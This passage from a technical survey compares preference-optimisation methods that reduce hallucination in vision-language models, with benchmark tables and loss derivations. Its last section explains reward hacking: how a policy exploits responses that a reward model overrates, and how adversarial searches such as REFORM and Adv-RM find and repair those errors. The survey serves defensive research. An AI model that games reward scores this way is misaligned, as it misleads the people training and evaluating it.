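One cause of hallucination is attention to the wrong parts of the picture. The model represents a picture as a sequence of image tokens, and an early layer shows how much attention each one receives. The researchers kept only the 500 tokens with the least attention and had the model describe the picture from those. This produced 10,000 pairs. In 6,000 of them, GPT-4o-mini rewrote the chosen response to match the length of the rejected one, so that length would not distinguish the two. In the other 4,000, it only reworded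 the rejected response.

Another cause is length, since LLaVA-1.5 hallucinated more as its output limit rose. For 6,000 long descriptions, the researchers cut the last two sentences and had the model continue, adding a phrase such as "Moreover" to stop it finishing early. They repeated this three times. The rejected description therefore starts the same as the chosen one and goes wrong only towards the end.

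The remaining 6,000 pairs deal with misleading text. GPT-4o-mini changed details of a correct description, such as the number or colour of objects. This false description came before the question in the prompt, and the answer the model gave when misled by it became the rejected response. The false description stays in the prompt during training, so the model learns to rely on the picture over the text.

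The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 on the description task of AMBER, a benchmark that reports coverage. All scores are percentages. BPO is an earlier dataset whose rejected answers come from weakening the image or having a language model insert errors.

| Training data | Pairs | Per response | Per object | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 35.1 | 7.6 | 51.8 |
| HDPO, all three kinds | 22,000 | 15.8 | 3.3 | 50.2 |
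| BPO | 180,000 | 33.5 | 5.0 | 58.8 |
| HDPO, misplaced attention only | 6,000 | 32.0 | 6.1 | 57.3 |
| Negatives written from noisy images | 6,000 | 47.5 | 9.2 | 58.7 |

HDPO more than halved the per-response hallucination rate with an eighth as many pairs as BPO, and coverage fell by only 1.6 points. The BPO model was also more accurate per object than the original model, but it mentioned more objects, so almost as many of its descriptions contained an error. A developer who wants complete descriptions might still prefer BPO. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of targeted data, because BPO's negatives contain hallucinations too.

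The last two rows are a fairer comparison because they use the same number of pairs and take their chosen responses from the same collection. Both sets raised coverage by at least five points, which suggests that the model learned from the chosen responses to describe more. The negatives based on misplaced attention also reduced errors, while those from noisy images increased them. So how the errors were provoked mattered a good deal, even with the number of pairs fixed.

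Fu and colleagues also trained the model on one, two and then all three kinds of pair, and measured hallucination on 500 pictures from COCO, a large collection of annotated photographs. The original model had a per-response rate of 51.2%. Training on the misleading-text pairs alone didn't change that rate, though it improved answers to yes-or-no questions. Adding the long continuations lowered the rate to 28.4%, and adding the attention pairs lowered it to 16.6%. Each step also added data, from 6,000 pairs to 12,000 and then 22,000, so the ablation can't separate the effect of a new kind of negative from that of a larger dataset. It also doesn't report coverage. The researchers tried several proportions of the three kinds and reported the best result, so the final rate may be somewhat too low.

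The best sign that HDPO does not work merely by shortening descriptions comes from a test that asked for 800-word answers. The original model and the HDPO model had almost the same coverage, 54.4% and 54.7%, but 45.1% of the original model's responses contained errors, compared with 21.4% of the HDPO model's. BPO reached 65.1% coverage, with errors in 55.3% of its responses.

### Feedback on single claims

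A second model can also find a model's errors without human annotators, by checking each statement. *RLAIF-V* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up to RLHF-V, sampled several on-policy responses to each prompt under identical conditions. A language model split each response into single claims and turned each claim into a yes-or-no question. For example, "The clock reads around 11:20" became "Does the clock read around 11:20?" A vision-language model answered the questions, and the response with fewer rejected claims became the chosen one.

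The same model wrote both responses in much the same style, so this method makes hard negatives without editing. It also works at a larger scale than hand correction. The researchers trained in four rounds of 4,000 prompts, with at most two pairs per prompt, and sampled new responses from the updated model in each round.

With a 34-billion-parameter model as the checker, the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5's hallucination rate on Object HalBench fell from 54.5% to 10.5% per response, below the checker's 12.6%, and from 27.8% to 5.2% per object. A different 12-billion-parameter model, used as its own checker, went from 19.4% to 4.5%.

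The researchers did not measure coverage, which matters because their scoring rule counts wrong claims. A response with ten claims and two errors loses to one with three claims and one error, although the second has a higher share of wrong claims. To reduce the risk of favoring responses that say less, the researchers dropped pairs until chosen and rejected responses had nearly the same average length in words, but a response of the same length can still make fewer checkable claims. Ranking by the share of wrong claims instead led to a higher hallucination rate in their tests, 27.1% against 13.3%. In a broader test that took helpfulness into account, the trained 7-billion-parameter model beat GPT-4V in 22.5% of comparisons, up from 16.2%, so its answers had probably not become much less informative.

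Checking single claims made the labels much more accurate. Human evaluators agreed with 96.7% of the resulting pairs, but with only 66.7% when the same kind of model scored whole responses. Training on the claim-level labels cut the hallucination rate from the untrained model's 54.5% to 20.6%, while training on the whole-response labels cut it only to 53.1%. Responses full of real hallucinations therefore barely helped when about a third of the labels were wrong.

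The researchers also tested their method against human correction, using the prompts from the RLHF-V dataset to train LLaVA-1.5.

| Chosen response | Rejected response | Per response (%) | Per object (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human correction | Original answer | 28.5 | 12.3 |
| Sampled from the model | Sampled from the model | 10.1 | 4.7 |
| Human correction | Sampled from the model | 25.7 | 11.8 |

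Yu and colleagues attribute the weak result for human correction partly to the use of other models' errors. The public RLHF-V dataset contains answers from five models, but none from the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5. The models that wrote most of the answers tend to fail on different kinds of question than LLaVA-1.5 does. Even a precise correction may therefore address a mistake that the model being trained rarely makes.

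That cannot be the whole explanation, because the negatives in the last row are LLaVA-1.5's own answers and the result is hardly better than in the first. When a person writes one response and the model writes the other, the two also differ in style, and the model can learn the style instead of the facts. Curci and colleagues saw the same kind of shortcut in text models. Negatives seem to work best when both they and the chosen responses come from the model being trained.

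### Easy pairs in a large hallucination dataset

In *DA-DPO*, Qiu, Ning and colleagues (2026) investigated why the BPO dataset's 180,000 pairs did not help more. They held out a tenth of the pairs and sorted them by difficulty. During training, the model's preference for the chosen response grew much faster on the easy pairs than on the hard ones. They call this overfitting to easy pairs and blame it for a loss of general ability.

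Their method estimates difficulty with two existing models. CLIP, which matches pictures with text, measures how much better the chosen response fits the picture than the rejected one does. LLaVA-1.5 supplies the difference between the two responses' log-probabilities. The researchers convert each gap to a score between 0 and 1, where a higher score means an easier pair. The average of the two scores, weighted by how reliably each model picks the chosen response, gives a number $d$. The loss on a pair is then

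$$-\log\sigma\big((1+d)\,\beta m\big)$$

where $m$ is the margin. The gradient with respect to the margin has size $(1+d)\beta\,\sigma(-(1+d)\beta m)$. At first this gives the easiest pairs, with $d$ near 1, about twice the push of the hardest. With $\beta$ at 0.2, the order reverses once the margin passes about 4.4. At a margin of 20, an easy pair gets only about a twenty-seventh of the push that a hard pair would get at the same margin. The method lets the model learn easy pairs quickly and then stops it from going much further.

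The table compares the method with ordinary DPO on the same data. The first two scores come from AMBER's description task, and SEED-Bench tests general understanding of images. All scores are percentages.

| Model | Training | Per response | Coverage | SEED-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | None | 36.4 | 51.0 | 66.1 |
| | DPO | 35.7 | 58.4 | 57.8 |
| | DA-DPO | 28.0 | 57.4 | 64.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | None | 33.9 | 52.4 | 67.5 |
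| | DPO | 45.7 | 61.9 | 53.5 |
| | DA-DPO | 32.2 | 59.0 | 61.4 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | None | 70.4 | 74.8 | 75.8 |
| | DPO | 59.0 | 66.5 | 73.7 |
| | DA-DPO | 51.8 | 64.1 | 75.6 |

For the smaller LLaVA-1.5, much of DA-DPO's apparent gain comes from a higher $\beta$. The ordinary DPO model used a $\beta$ of 0.1, while DA-DPO used 0.2 and then multiplied it by up to two. When Qiu and colleagues raised $\beta$ to 0.2 in ordinary DPO, the per-response rate fell from 35.7% to 30.0% with coverage unchanged, leaving a difference of two points between the methods. A gap of that size may mean little, since Fu and colleagues had scored the same published BPO model at 33.5% instead of 35.7%. DA-DPO's benefit for general ability is more convincing, because ordinary DPO scored between 47.9% and 57.7% on SEED-Bench at every $\beta$ Qiu and colleagues tried.

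Results for LLaVA-OneVision, a newer and more verbose model, show why coverage matters. DA-DPO cut its per-response rate by 18.6 points, but coverage also fell by 10.7 points, and the per-object rate only fell from 8.4% to 7.0%. Much of the improvement probably came from mentioning fewer objects. With ordinary DPO, the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 described much more, so its per-response rate rose by almost 12 points even though its per-object rate fell slightly.

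The evidence on difficulty is mixed. The researchers split BPO into quarters by difficulty and trained a separate model on each with ordinary DPO. When LLaVA-1.5's log-probabilities defined difficulty, the model trained on the hardest quarter had a per-response rate of 35.4%, while the other three had rates of 30.5% to 32.4%. It also had the highest coverage, at 59.1%. When CLIP's measure defined difficulty, all four rates were between 37.5% and 38.9%. The researchers suspect that some "rejected" answers in the hardest quarter are correct, the same problem that makes difficulty filtering unreliable for text models. Deleting the easiest 10%, 25% or 50% of pairs did not steadily improve results either.

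These runs suggest that most of the 180,000 pairs were redundant for reducing hallucination. Training on any one log-probability quarter of them gave a per-response hallucination rate at least as low as training on the full set. DA-DPO trained on 10,000 human-ranked pairs from LLaVA-RLHF had a rate of 27.6%, about the same as when trained on all of BPO. But coverage was 50.7% with the smaller dataset and 57.4% with BPO, so the larger dataset produced fuller descriptions.

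### Induced hallucinations in reasoning models

Newer vision-language models often write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through the Chain*, found that two such models hallucinated more than a non-reasoning model, and that reasoning models attended less to the image. Errors in the reasoning usually carried over to the answer, and when the reasoning contained no hallucinations, the answer almost always contained none either.

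Their method, C3PO, therefore corrects the reasoning as well as the answer. It uses 20,000 prompts from the RLAIF-V data. The researchers first fine-tuned each model on its own reasoning with the least informative 10% of tokens removed. For preference training, a stronger model corrected the reasoning with as few changes as possible. The chosen response combined this corrected reasoning with a reference answer.

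Each chosen response has three rejected ones. The first is the model's ordinary output. For the second, the researchers masked 30% of the picture, so the model had to guess what was missing. For the third, they told the model to invent plausible details that the picture does not support. Training pairs all three with the original picture, so only the text serves as the negative. Each rejected response has its own sigmoid term in the loss, which avoids the shared weight that hurt DMPO.

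The table shows per-response rates, in per cent, on 300 COCO pictures. The researchers adapted two earlier methods, RLAIF-V and OPA-DPO, as baselines. OPA-DPO first brings the reference model closer to the preference data.

| Model | Before | RLAIF-V | OPA-DPO | C3PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Onevision | 36.7 | 39.0 | 36.7 | 35.0 |
| Orsta-R1 | 40.7 | 39.7 | 41.7 | 35.3 |
| MM-Eureka | 44.0 | 41.3 | 41.3 | 40.0 |
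| MM-R1 | 37.0 | 38.7 | 36.3 | 35.0 |
| ThinkLite | 41.7 | 40.3 | 40.0 | 38.0 |

C3PO did best on every model, but its gains of 1.7 to 5.4 points are much smaller than the 44-point drop RLAIF-V achieved with LLaVA-1.5. On these models, RLAIF-V lowered the rate by at most 2.7 points and raised it in two cases. The adapted version of RLAIF-V may not have suited reasoning models, but the large reductions from 2023 and 2024 are still a poor guide to how the same negatives will affect newer models.

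To isolate the effect of the induced negatives, Fang and colleagues trained Orsta-R1 without them. The per-response rate rose from 35.3% to 37.0% (about five captions), the per-object rate from 6.9% to 7.9%, and the share of sentences with a hallucination from 26.3% to 28.4%. All three rates were lower with the induced negatives, but leaving them out also removed two of the three comparisons for each prompt, so part of the benefit may come from having more pairs. Fang and colleagues did not measure coverage. On a different set of pictures, C3PO's descriptions generally contained more words and sentences than the original models' did, so the models are unlikely to have hallucinated less simply by writing less.

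## Altered images as negatives for models that ignore the picture

A pair of captions can teach a model to avoid a phrase without teaching it to use the photograph. If the rejected caption contains "beside a frisbee", the model can widen the margin between the captions by making that phrase less likely for every picture, and the loss falls just as it would if the model had used the photograph.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *mDPO*, tested whether preference training makes use of the pictures. They used DPO to train Bunny, a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model, with and without the images, on 10,000 preference pairs from Silkie, a collection of answers by 12 models to questions about images. The two versions did about equally well on MMHal-Bench, a set of 96 questions about pictures for which GPT-4 scores the answers from 0 to 6. Even with the pictures, DPO raised the score only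 from 2.11 to 2.28, and its results did not improve as the dataset grew. This shows that the pictures added nothing to what the model learned from these pairs, though it doesn't prove that the trained model ignores pictures when it answers.

### Changing the picture instead of the answer

The remedy in mDPO is a second kind of pair, which keeps the answer and changes the picture. Write $m$ for the true picture, $m'$ for an altered one and $x$ for the question alone. The change in an answer's log-probability from the reference model now depends on the picture, so $\Delta(y)$ becomes $\Delta(y\mid m)$ or $\Delta(y\mid m')$. The image loss compares the two:

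$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w\mid m)-\Delta(y_w\mid m')]\big)$$

The loss compares the same caption's probability with the true picture and with the altered one, so any preference for certain wording regardless of the picture cancels out. Training can lower the loss only by raising the caption's probability with the true picture relative to its probability with the altered one.

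This loss can also fall when the caption becomes less likely with both pictures, as long as its probability drops more with the altered one. mDPO therefore adds an anchor, $-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta(y_w\mid m))$, which pushes up the chosen answer's probability with the true picture. The full loss is the sum of ordinary DPO, the image term and the anchor. The table shows results in per cent, with the same 10,000 pairs for both methods.

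| Model | Training | Object HalBench, per response | AMBER, per response | AMBER, coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bunny 3B | None | 43.0 | 64.9 | 75.6 |
| | DPO | 44.3 | 58.9 | 74.1 |
| | mDPO | 27.0 | 37.7 | 67.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | None | 54.7 | 34.7 | 51.8 |
| | DPO | 49.0 | 34.5 | 55.1 |
| | mDPO | 35.7 | 24.5 | 52.4 |

Some of Bunny's improvement comes from describing less, since its coverage fell by eight points, but its per-object hallucination rate on AMBER also halved, from 9.8% to 4.9%. LLaVA-1.5 described about as much as before. The clearest sign that Bunny had begun to use the pictures is its score on false-premise questions, which was 4.17 after mDPO compared with 1.50 after DPO. But these questions are only one of eight categories in a small test, and Bunny's score on attribute questions fell from 3.92 before training to 3.08.

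The image term contributed most to mDPO's improvement. Removing it raised Bunny's hallucination rate on Object HalBench from 27.0% to 40.3%, while removing the anchor raised it to 34.3%. Unlike DPO, mDPO also kept improving as the dataset grew, so more data helped once the loss depended on the pictures.

### The normalising term

The derivation of DPO relies on a cancellation that fails when the pictures differ. In full, the reward of an answer is

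$$r(m,x,y)=\beta\,\Delta(y\mid m)+\beta\log Z(m,x),\qquad Z(m,x)=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid m,x)\,e^{r(m,x,y)/\beta}$$

The normalising term $Z$ sums over every possible answer, so nobody can compute it in practice. In ordinary DPO it cancels because both responses share a picture and a question. Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization*, point out that mDPO's image term compares two different pictures. A constant $c=\beta\log[Z(m,x)/Z(m',x)]$ should therefore remain inside the sigmoid, but mDPO leaves it out.

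The constant doesn't depend on the parameters being trained, so omitting it changes only the weight of each pair's gradient, not its direction. The weight should be $\sigma(-(u+c))$, where $u$ is $\beta$ times the difference in brackets, but mDPO uses $\sigma(-u)$. At the first step, mDPO gives every pair a weight of 0.5, while the correct weight would be 0.12 if $c$ were 2 and 0.88 if $c$ were −2. Omitting the constant departs from the theory, but a loss can work well without following from a reward model, and wrong weights alone would make training less efficient but not necessarily make it fail.

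Their alternative, SymMPO, finds a similar picture $m'$ and a correct answer $y'$ for it, then uses each answer as the negative for the other picture:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta[\Delta(y\mid m)-\Delta(y'\mid m)]\big)-\log\sigma\big(\beta[\Delta(y'\mid m')-\Delta(y\mid m')]\big)$$

Each sigmoid now contains a single picture, so $Z$ cancels. The symmetry also removes the benefit of learning the wording alone. If the model favoured $y$ over $y'$ by one scaled unit with both pictures, the first term would fall from 0.69 to 0.31, but the second would rise from 0.69 to 1.31. When one picture shows a dog with a frisbee and the other shows a dog without one, each term acts as a counterexample pair for the other.

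The researchers used 21,400 pictures with questions and matched each picture with its nearest neighbour according to CLIP. Qwen2.5-VL wrote a detailed description of each picture. Using that description, a language model sorted the claims in sampled answers into true and false and wrote the chosen and rejected answers. SymMPO also has an anchor and a term that keeps the margins for the two pictures similar. The table shows results, in per cent, for three methods used on the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 with the same data.

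| Test | Before | DPO | mDPO | SymMPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object HalBench, descriptions with a hallucination | 56.5 | 12.9 | 19.9 | 19.5 |
| MMHal-Bench, answers with a hallucination | 56.2 | 49.0 | 50.0 | 42.7 |
| AMBER, correct yes-or-no answers | 71.8 | 71.3 | 80.6 | 82.6 |
| HallusionBench, correct answers | 41.7 | 40.2 | 42.8 | 44.3 |

Both image methods clearly beat DPO on AMBER's yes-or-no questions but did worse than it on free descriptions. Liu and colleagues suspect that the generated descriptions missed fine details and so introduced errors into the training answers. That explanation is incomplete, because DPO used the same answers. The DPO model may have described less, but they did not measure this.

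SymMPO's lead over mDPO is small except on MMHal-Bench, where it is seven questions. Removing the symmetric loss from SymMPO lowered its AMBER accuracy by only 0.9 points and slightly improved its Object HalBench rate, to 18.1%. The theoretical correction therefore seems to matter less in practice than including some comparison between pictures.

### Targeted alterations and random ones

The value of an altered picture depends on how researchers make it. Several studies also trained on a random version with the same number of examples, which helps separate the benefit of targeting from the benefit of an extra picture or answer.

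The simplest alteration is mDPO's random crop of less than 20% of the picture. It is not entirely clear from the paper whether the crop keeps or removes that part, but the paper's description of the result as having too little visual information suggests that the crop keeps it. A random negative would instead be an unrelated picture.

*Modality-Balancing Preference Optimization of Large Multimodal Models by Adversarial Negative Mining* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) uses the altered picture only to produce a rejected answer. Its method, MBPO, takes a picture, a question and a good answer, then changes the pixels in 20 small steps, each in the direction that makes the good answer less likely. The model then answers from the altered picture and, with less visual evidence, tends to guess based on what is usual. Training uses this guess as the rejected answer for the original picture, so the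 normalising problem doesn't arise.

To find answers that depend on the picture, the researchers measured how much more likely each answer was with the real image than with a blank one, and kept the top 10,000 of 60,000. In the random version, the model answers from pictures with random noise. The full method adds about 2,000 questions with checkable answers, and the model generates new answers to these questions during training.

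A single altered picture can cover only a few kinds of error. *Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents MISP-DPO, which gives each answer three rejected pictures. It uses just over 5,000 examples from the RLHF-V dataset and picks the rejected pictures from the COCO photographs. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes its input with a few active features, analyses how each candidate differs from the true picture. The method favours candidates with large or unusual differences, then adds others that differ from those already picked. For a photograph of a fruit cake, it picked other cakes, sandwiches and a scene with a cake in the background.

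The loss compares the true picture with all three at once:

$$\mathcal{L}=\log\Big(1+\sum_{i=1}^{3}e^{a_i}\Big),\qquad a_i=\beta\,[\Delta(y_w\mid m'_i)-\Delta(y_w\mid m)]$$

Each picture's share of the gradient is proportional to $e^{a_i}$. If the model has separated two of the three pictures by a scaled margin of 4 and the third by 0, the third gets about 96% of the weight, so the easy pictures do not dominate the gradient. Importance sampling corrects for uneven selection by dividing each picture's contribution by its probability of being selected, so a picture four times as likely to be picked counts a quarter as much. The random version uses three randomly drawn COCO pictures.

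Oriented Pickup Preference Optimization (OPPO) orders three views of one picture by how clearly they show the evidence. *Clearer Sight, Fewer Lies* (Zou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that models often attend to the right part of a picture even when they answer wrongly. OPPO stretches the picture to enlarge that part, and makes a weaker view by adding noise with a diffusion process. Training makes the correct answer gain more probability with the enlarged view than with the original, and more with the original than with the noisy view. The training set has 8,000 examples. The random version shifts the attention map so that the wrong part is enlarged.

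The table gives the percentage of responses with a hallucination. MISP-DPO's figures come from MMHal-Bench and the others from Object HalBench, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. SymMPO is missing because it did not test randomly chosen pictures.

| Method and model | Before | Random version | Targeted version |
|---|---|---|---|
| mDPO, Bunny 3B | 43.0 | 40.7 | 27.0 |
| MBPO without the extra questions, Qwen2-VL 7B | 10.9 | 10.2 | 7.8 |
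| MBPO without the extra questions, Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 14.1 | 12.4 | 7.5 |
| MISP-DPO, LLaVA-1.5 7B | 51.0 | 36.5 | 32.3 |
| MISP-DPO, Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 18.1 | 16.7 | 11.5 |
| MISP-DPO, Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 22.3 | 16.7 | 13.5 |
| OPPO, LLaVA-NeXT 8B | 11.3 | 7.5 | 4.3 |

The targeted version did better in every row. For mDPO, the random picture was barely better on this test than training without any image term, which gave 40.3%. An unrelated picture is an easy negative because the model can reject it from its general subject. On MMHal-Bench, however, the random picture raised the score from 2.36 to 2.81, compared with 2.96 for the crop.

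MBPO's comparison of adversarial and random noise is the cleanest because both versions use the same pictures, questions and chosen answers. Adversarial noise reduced hallucination about four times as much as random noise. For Qwen2.5-VL, the 10,000 adversarial pairs also reduced hallucination more than the public BPO dataset of 180,000 pairs, which left the rate at 9.9%. More aggressive alteration was not always better. With 5 steps of adversarial change instead of 20, Qwen2-VL's hallucination rate was lower on Object HalBench, at 4.5%, but higher on MMHal-Bench, at 40% against 33%.

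MISP-DPO's gains over random pictures amount to three to five questions out of 96. On the larger Qwen model, plain DPO, which uses no altered pictures, matched its hallucination rate of 11.5%. Choosing the three most similar pictures gave 12.5% on that model but 19.8% on the smaller one, worse than random pictures, so similarity alone does not make a good negative. In these tests, mDPO led to more hallucination than plain DPO on all three models, which suggests that its original gains depend on the data or settings.

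OPPO's random version changes the enlarged view and leaves the noisy one alone, so it tests whether enlarging the right part matters rather than serving as a random negative. Zou and colleagues sorted yes-or-no questions by how much of the model's attention fell on the relevant region. OPPO's lead over the random version grew from 0.4 points in the group with the least accurate attention to 2.6 points in the most accurate group. Making the weaker view with diffusion noise gave a hallucination rate of 4.3%, compared with 5.2% for blur and 6.1% for blacking out the relevant part.

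OPPO is also one of the few methods that reduced errors while the model described more of the image. On AMBER, LLaVA-1.5's per-response error rate fell from 40.4% to 14.9%, and its coverage rose from 50.1% to 59.3%. With the newer Qwen2.5-VL, the error rate fell only from 21.1% to 19.2%.

### When the altered picture leaves the answer true

The image loss assumes that the alteration makes the answer less accurate. If a crop removes only some grass, "A dog lies on the grass" still describes the result, so the altered picture is a false negative, and training makes an accurate caption less likely for it. Whether an alteration produces a false negative depends on the question as well as the picture. Cropping out the sky matters for a question about the weather but not for one about the dog.

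Milder alterations carry more of this risk. When Wang and colleagues replaced their small crops with a standard set of image changes designed to produce similar pictures, Bunny's hallucination rate rose from 27.0% to 32.3%. They suggest that the changed pictures were not clearly worse than the originals. The rate was still well below the 40.7% with unrelated pictures, so in this experiment negatives that were too easy did more harm than negatives that were sometimes false.

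A rejected answer generated from an altered picture can still be correct. In one of MBPO's examples, the photograph shows a dog with its head out of a car window. Qwen2-VL correctly answered that the dog was riding in a car and looking outside when random noise was added, but put the dog in a stroller when the noise was adversarial. Part of the advantage of adversarial noise may therefore be that it produces answers that are actually wrong.

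Video has the same difficulty, because reversing or trimming a clip may not affect the answer to a given question. *PaMi-VDPO* (2025) makes several altered versions of each clip, so that at least one should conflict with the answer, and gives more weight to the versions that change the model's output most. This avoids having a person check each clip, but a large change in output does not prove that the answer has become false. If a model largely ignores the video, its output would also change little with any of the versions.

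OPPO's theory assumes that the same answer is correct for all three views and that only the strength of the evidence changes. Zou and colleagues call the objective ill-posed when the evidence disappears completely, since the model can then only guess. Their approach may make the model less willing to give correct answers about poor-quality pictures. On a test of reading degraded documents, OPPO lowered the starting model's accuracy from 43.5% to 31.6%. But plain DPO lowered it more, to 29.0%, so the noisy pictures are unlikely to be the main cause of the drop.

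A more direct solution is to edit the picture so that the answer becomes false. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026) made 19,453 such edits in *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies*. In 15,738 of them, an image editor added the made-up detail from the rejected answer. In the rest, it changed the picture to contradict a detail in the chosen answer. A language model then corrected the answer for the edited picture by changing only the affected words. During training, both pictures appear in one prompt with an instruction about which to use, so the normalising term cancels here too.

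Deng and colleagues argue that similar or newly generated pictures differ from the original in style and background, so a model can tell them apart without checking the relevant fact. A local edit leaves fewer such clues, and the edited pictures improved several other training methods as well as Deng and colleagues' own. The kind of edit still matters, since turning a brown dog black makes "a brown dog" false, while adding a frisbee to the lawn only makes "A dog lies on the grass" incomplete.

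## Reward models trained on their own mistakes

A reward model that gives high scores to captions mentioning a nonexistent frisbee can do more harm than a single wrong caption, because every model trained against it can learn the same mistake. Developers also use reward models to rank answers and label new preference pairs, so one scoring error can affect several stages of training. Several recent methods therefore build preference pairs that target the reward model's own mistakes.

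### How a policy exploits scoring errors

RLHF trains a language model, known as the policy, to score well, with a penalty for drifting from the reference model. The best solution is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the score and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose that one response in a thousand is nonsense that the reward model overrates, and that $\beta$ is 1. If the nonsense scores 5 points above everything else, its share of the policy's responses rises from 0.1% to 13%. If it scores 10 points above, its share rises to 96%. A test on ordinary preference pairs would hardly ever include the nonsense, so a reward model could look accurate and still ruin the policy. Researchers call this reward hacking.

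Strong reward models contain such errors. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to search for them in three leading reward models, the largest with 340 billion parameters. The search succeeded more than 80% of the time. Some of the overrated responses had no punctuation, and others had random text in the middle.

### REFORM

Pathmanathan and Huang's search for misjudged responses is part of REFORM, a method that uses those responses to retrain the reward model. A response counts as misjudged if it is clearly good or clearly bad and the reward model's score contradicts that.

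Pathmanathan and Huang used two safety datasets, Anthropic's Helpful-Harmless data (42,537 pairs) and PKU Beavertails (75,077 pairs). They first trained an ordinary Mistral 7B reward model on each dataset. They then selected the 5% of pairs with the lowest loss, because earlier work suggested that such pairs influence a reward model most. The search turns these easy pairs into hard ones.

To make a bad response that scores well, the researchers trained a language model on the dataset with its labels reversed, so that it tends to write bad responses. It writes the new response one token at a time, and each token is the one that maximises

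$$r(x,\,y_{<i}\,t)+\alpha\log\pi_{\text{bad}}(t\mid x,y_{<i})$$

$t$ ranges over the language model's five most likely next tokens, and $r$ is the reward model's score for the text so far with $t$ added. The second term, weighted by $\alpha$, keeps the text fluent. To produce a good response that scores badly, the method uses a language model trained on the correct labels to propose tokens, and searches for low scores instead of high ones. Scoring unfinished text is a shortcut, since the reward model was trained on complete responses.

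The researchers then keep only the new responses that the reward model misranks. They keep a good response if it scores below the pair's original rejected response, and a bad response if it scores above the original chosen one. They pair each kept response with the original it was compared with, label the pair correctly, and train a new reward model from scratch on the old and new pairs together. The added pairs increased the Helpful-Harmless set by 10%, to 46,790 pairs.

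In one example, a user asks how to attack a bank's computers. The ordinary reward model scored a refusal full of stray capital letters at −1.21 and an answer with advice on the attack at 2.08. The new pair marks the refusal as better. However, the search can't repair a pair whose original label already rewards a harmful answer. In a second example, a misspelled answer about stealing personal data scored 6.03, while the original chosen response scored 3.38. But that chosen response also explained how to steal the data, so the new pair mainly teaches the reward model to mark down misspelling.

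It matters that the new data includes good responses the reward model underrated as well as bad ones it overrated. If every misspelled response in the new data were a rejected one, the model could learn to penalise misspelling and ignore harm. Including pairs where a clumsily written refusal is the chosen response helps counter this, because in those pairs bad spelling or odd capitals do not make a safe answer unsafe. Underrated good responses are also harder to find. Random changes and prompts to another language model turned up plenty of overrated bad responses but did poorly at finding underrated good ones.

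To test robustness, the researchers applied their four alterations (padding, capitals, repetition and misspelling) to responses from 512 test pairs per dataset. On average, REFORM lost less accuracy than both the ordinary reward model and RRM, a method that recombines existing responses. RRM used 340,296 training pairs, compared with 46,790 for REFORM. Capitalisation was the exception, where REFORM did slightly worse. The test favours REFORM somewhat, because the failures in its training data often contained misspellings, stray capitals or padding.

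On unaltered pairs, accuracy fell from 63.28% to 62.69% on the Helpful-Harmless data and from 68.75% to 67.01% on Beavertails. These drops are about three and nine pairs out of 512, so they could be due to chance. Policies trained against the new reward model were about as readable as before and slightly less harmful.

The new pairs work only when combined with the original ones. When the researchers fine-tuned the existing Beavertails reward model on the failures alone, its accuracy on unaltered pairs fell to 51.51%, close to chance. Adding a term to keep its internal representations close to their starting point raised accuracy only to 52.32%. A likely reason is that every new pair contradicts the reward model's current scores, so the model can fit them all by reversing its judgements in general, and without the original data it has no training examples that discourage this.

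### Adding only misjudged bad responses

Bukharin and colleagues' method, Adv-RM, adds only bad responses. It uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to write text that the target reward model scores highly and a second reward model scores very low. A response qualifies if the target scores it above the average for ordinary responses and the two reward models disagree unusually strongly. It becomes the rejected response in a new pair, and an ordinary response with an above-average score becomes the chosen one.

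This saves the cost of human labels, but it works only if strong disagreement is a reliable sign of a bad response. In a test that used a stronger reward model in place of human judgement, disagreement was almost uncorrelated with the quality of ordinary responses (−0.05). For the responses from the search, the correlation was −0.70. The method therefore relies on extreme cases, where the label is fairly reliable.

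After two rounds of adding about 1,000 new pairs and retraining from scratch, the search no longer succeeded. A policy could then train for three times as many steps as with a conventional reward model before it showed reward hacking. This is stronger evidence than accuracy on altered text, because it tests what happens when a policy exploits the scores. In every new pair, the preferred response is ordinary text and the rejected one is strange, so the reward model may also learn to mark down good answers that are unusual. REFORM's misjudged good responses offer some protection against that.

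Both methods search for errors without specifying them in advance. Training against one chosen kind of error often doesn't protect against others. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, penalised reward models whenever an edited response outscored its clean original. Training on swapped words or small changes to the model's input left the models vulnerable to inserted sentences. Training on several kinds of edit together protected them better than training on any single kind, sometimes even against the attack that the single kind targeted. The combined training also reduced reward hacking in policies trained afterwards.

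### Human labels where they are most needed

A reward model can also show which existing labels are probably wrong. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4o to label every pair, trains a reward model on those labels, and sorts the pairs by how strongly the model's scores agree with the labels. Labels that the scores strongly support are usually right. The method reverses labels that the scores strongly contradict, and people label some of the pairs ranked just above those, where the scores are less decisive.

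The next reward model trains on the human-labelled pairs, each repeated four times, and on the pairs whose labels look safe. The method leaves out many of the doubtful pairs in between. It repeats this for several rounds on a random quarter of the dataset, and the final reward model then labels the whole dataset.

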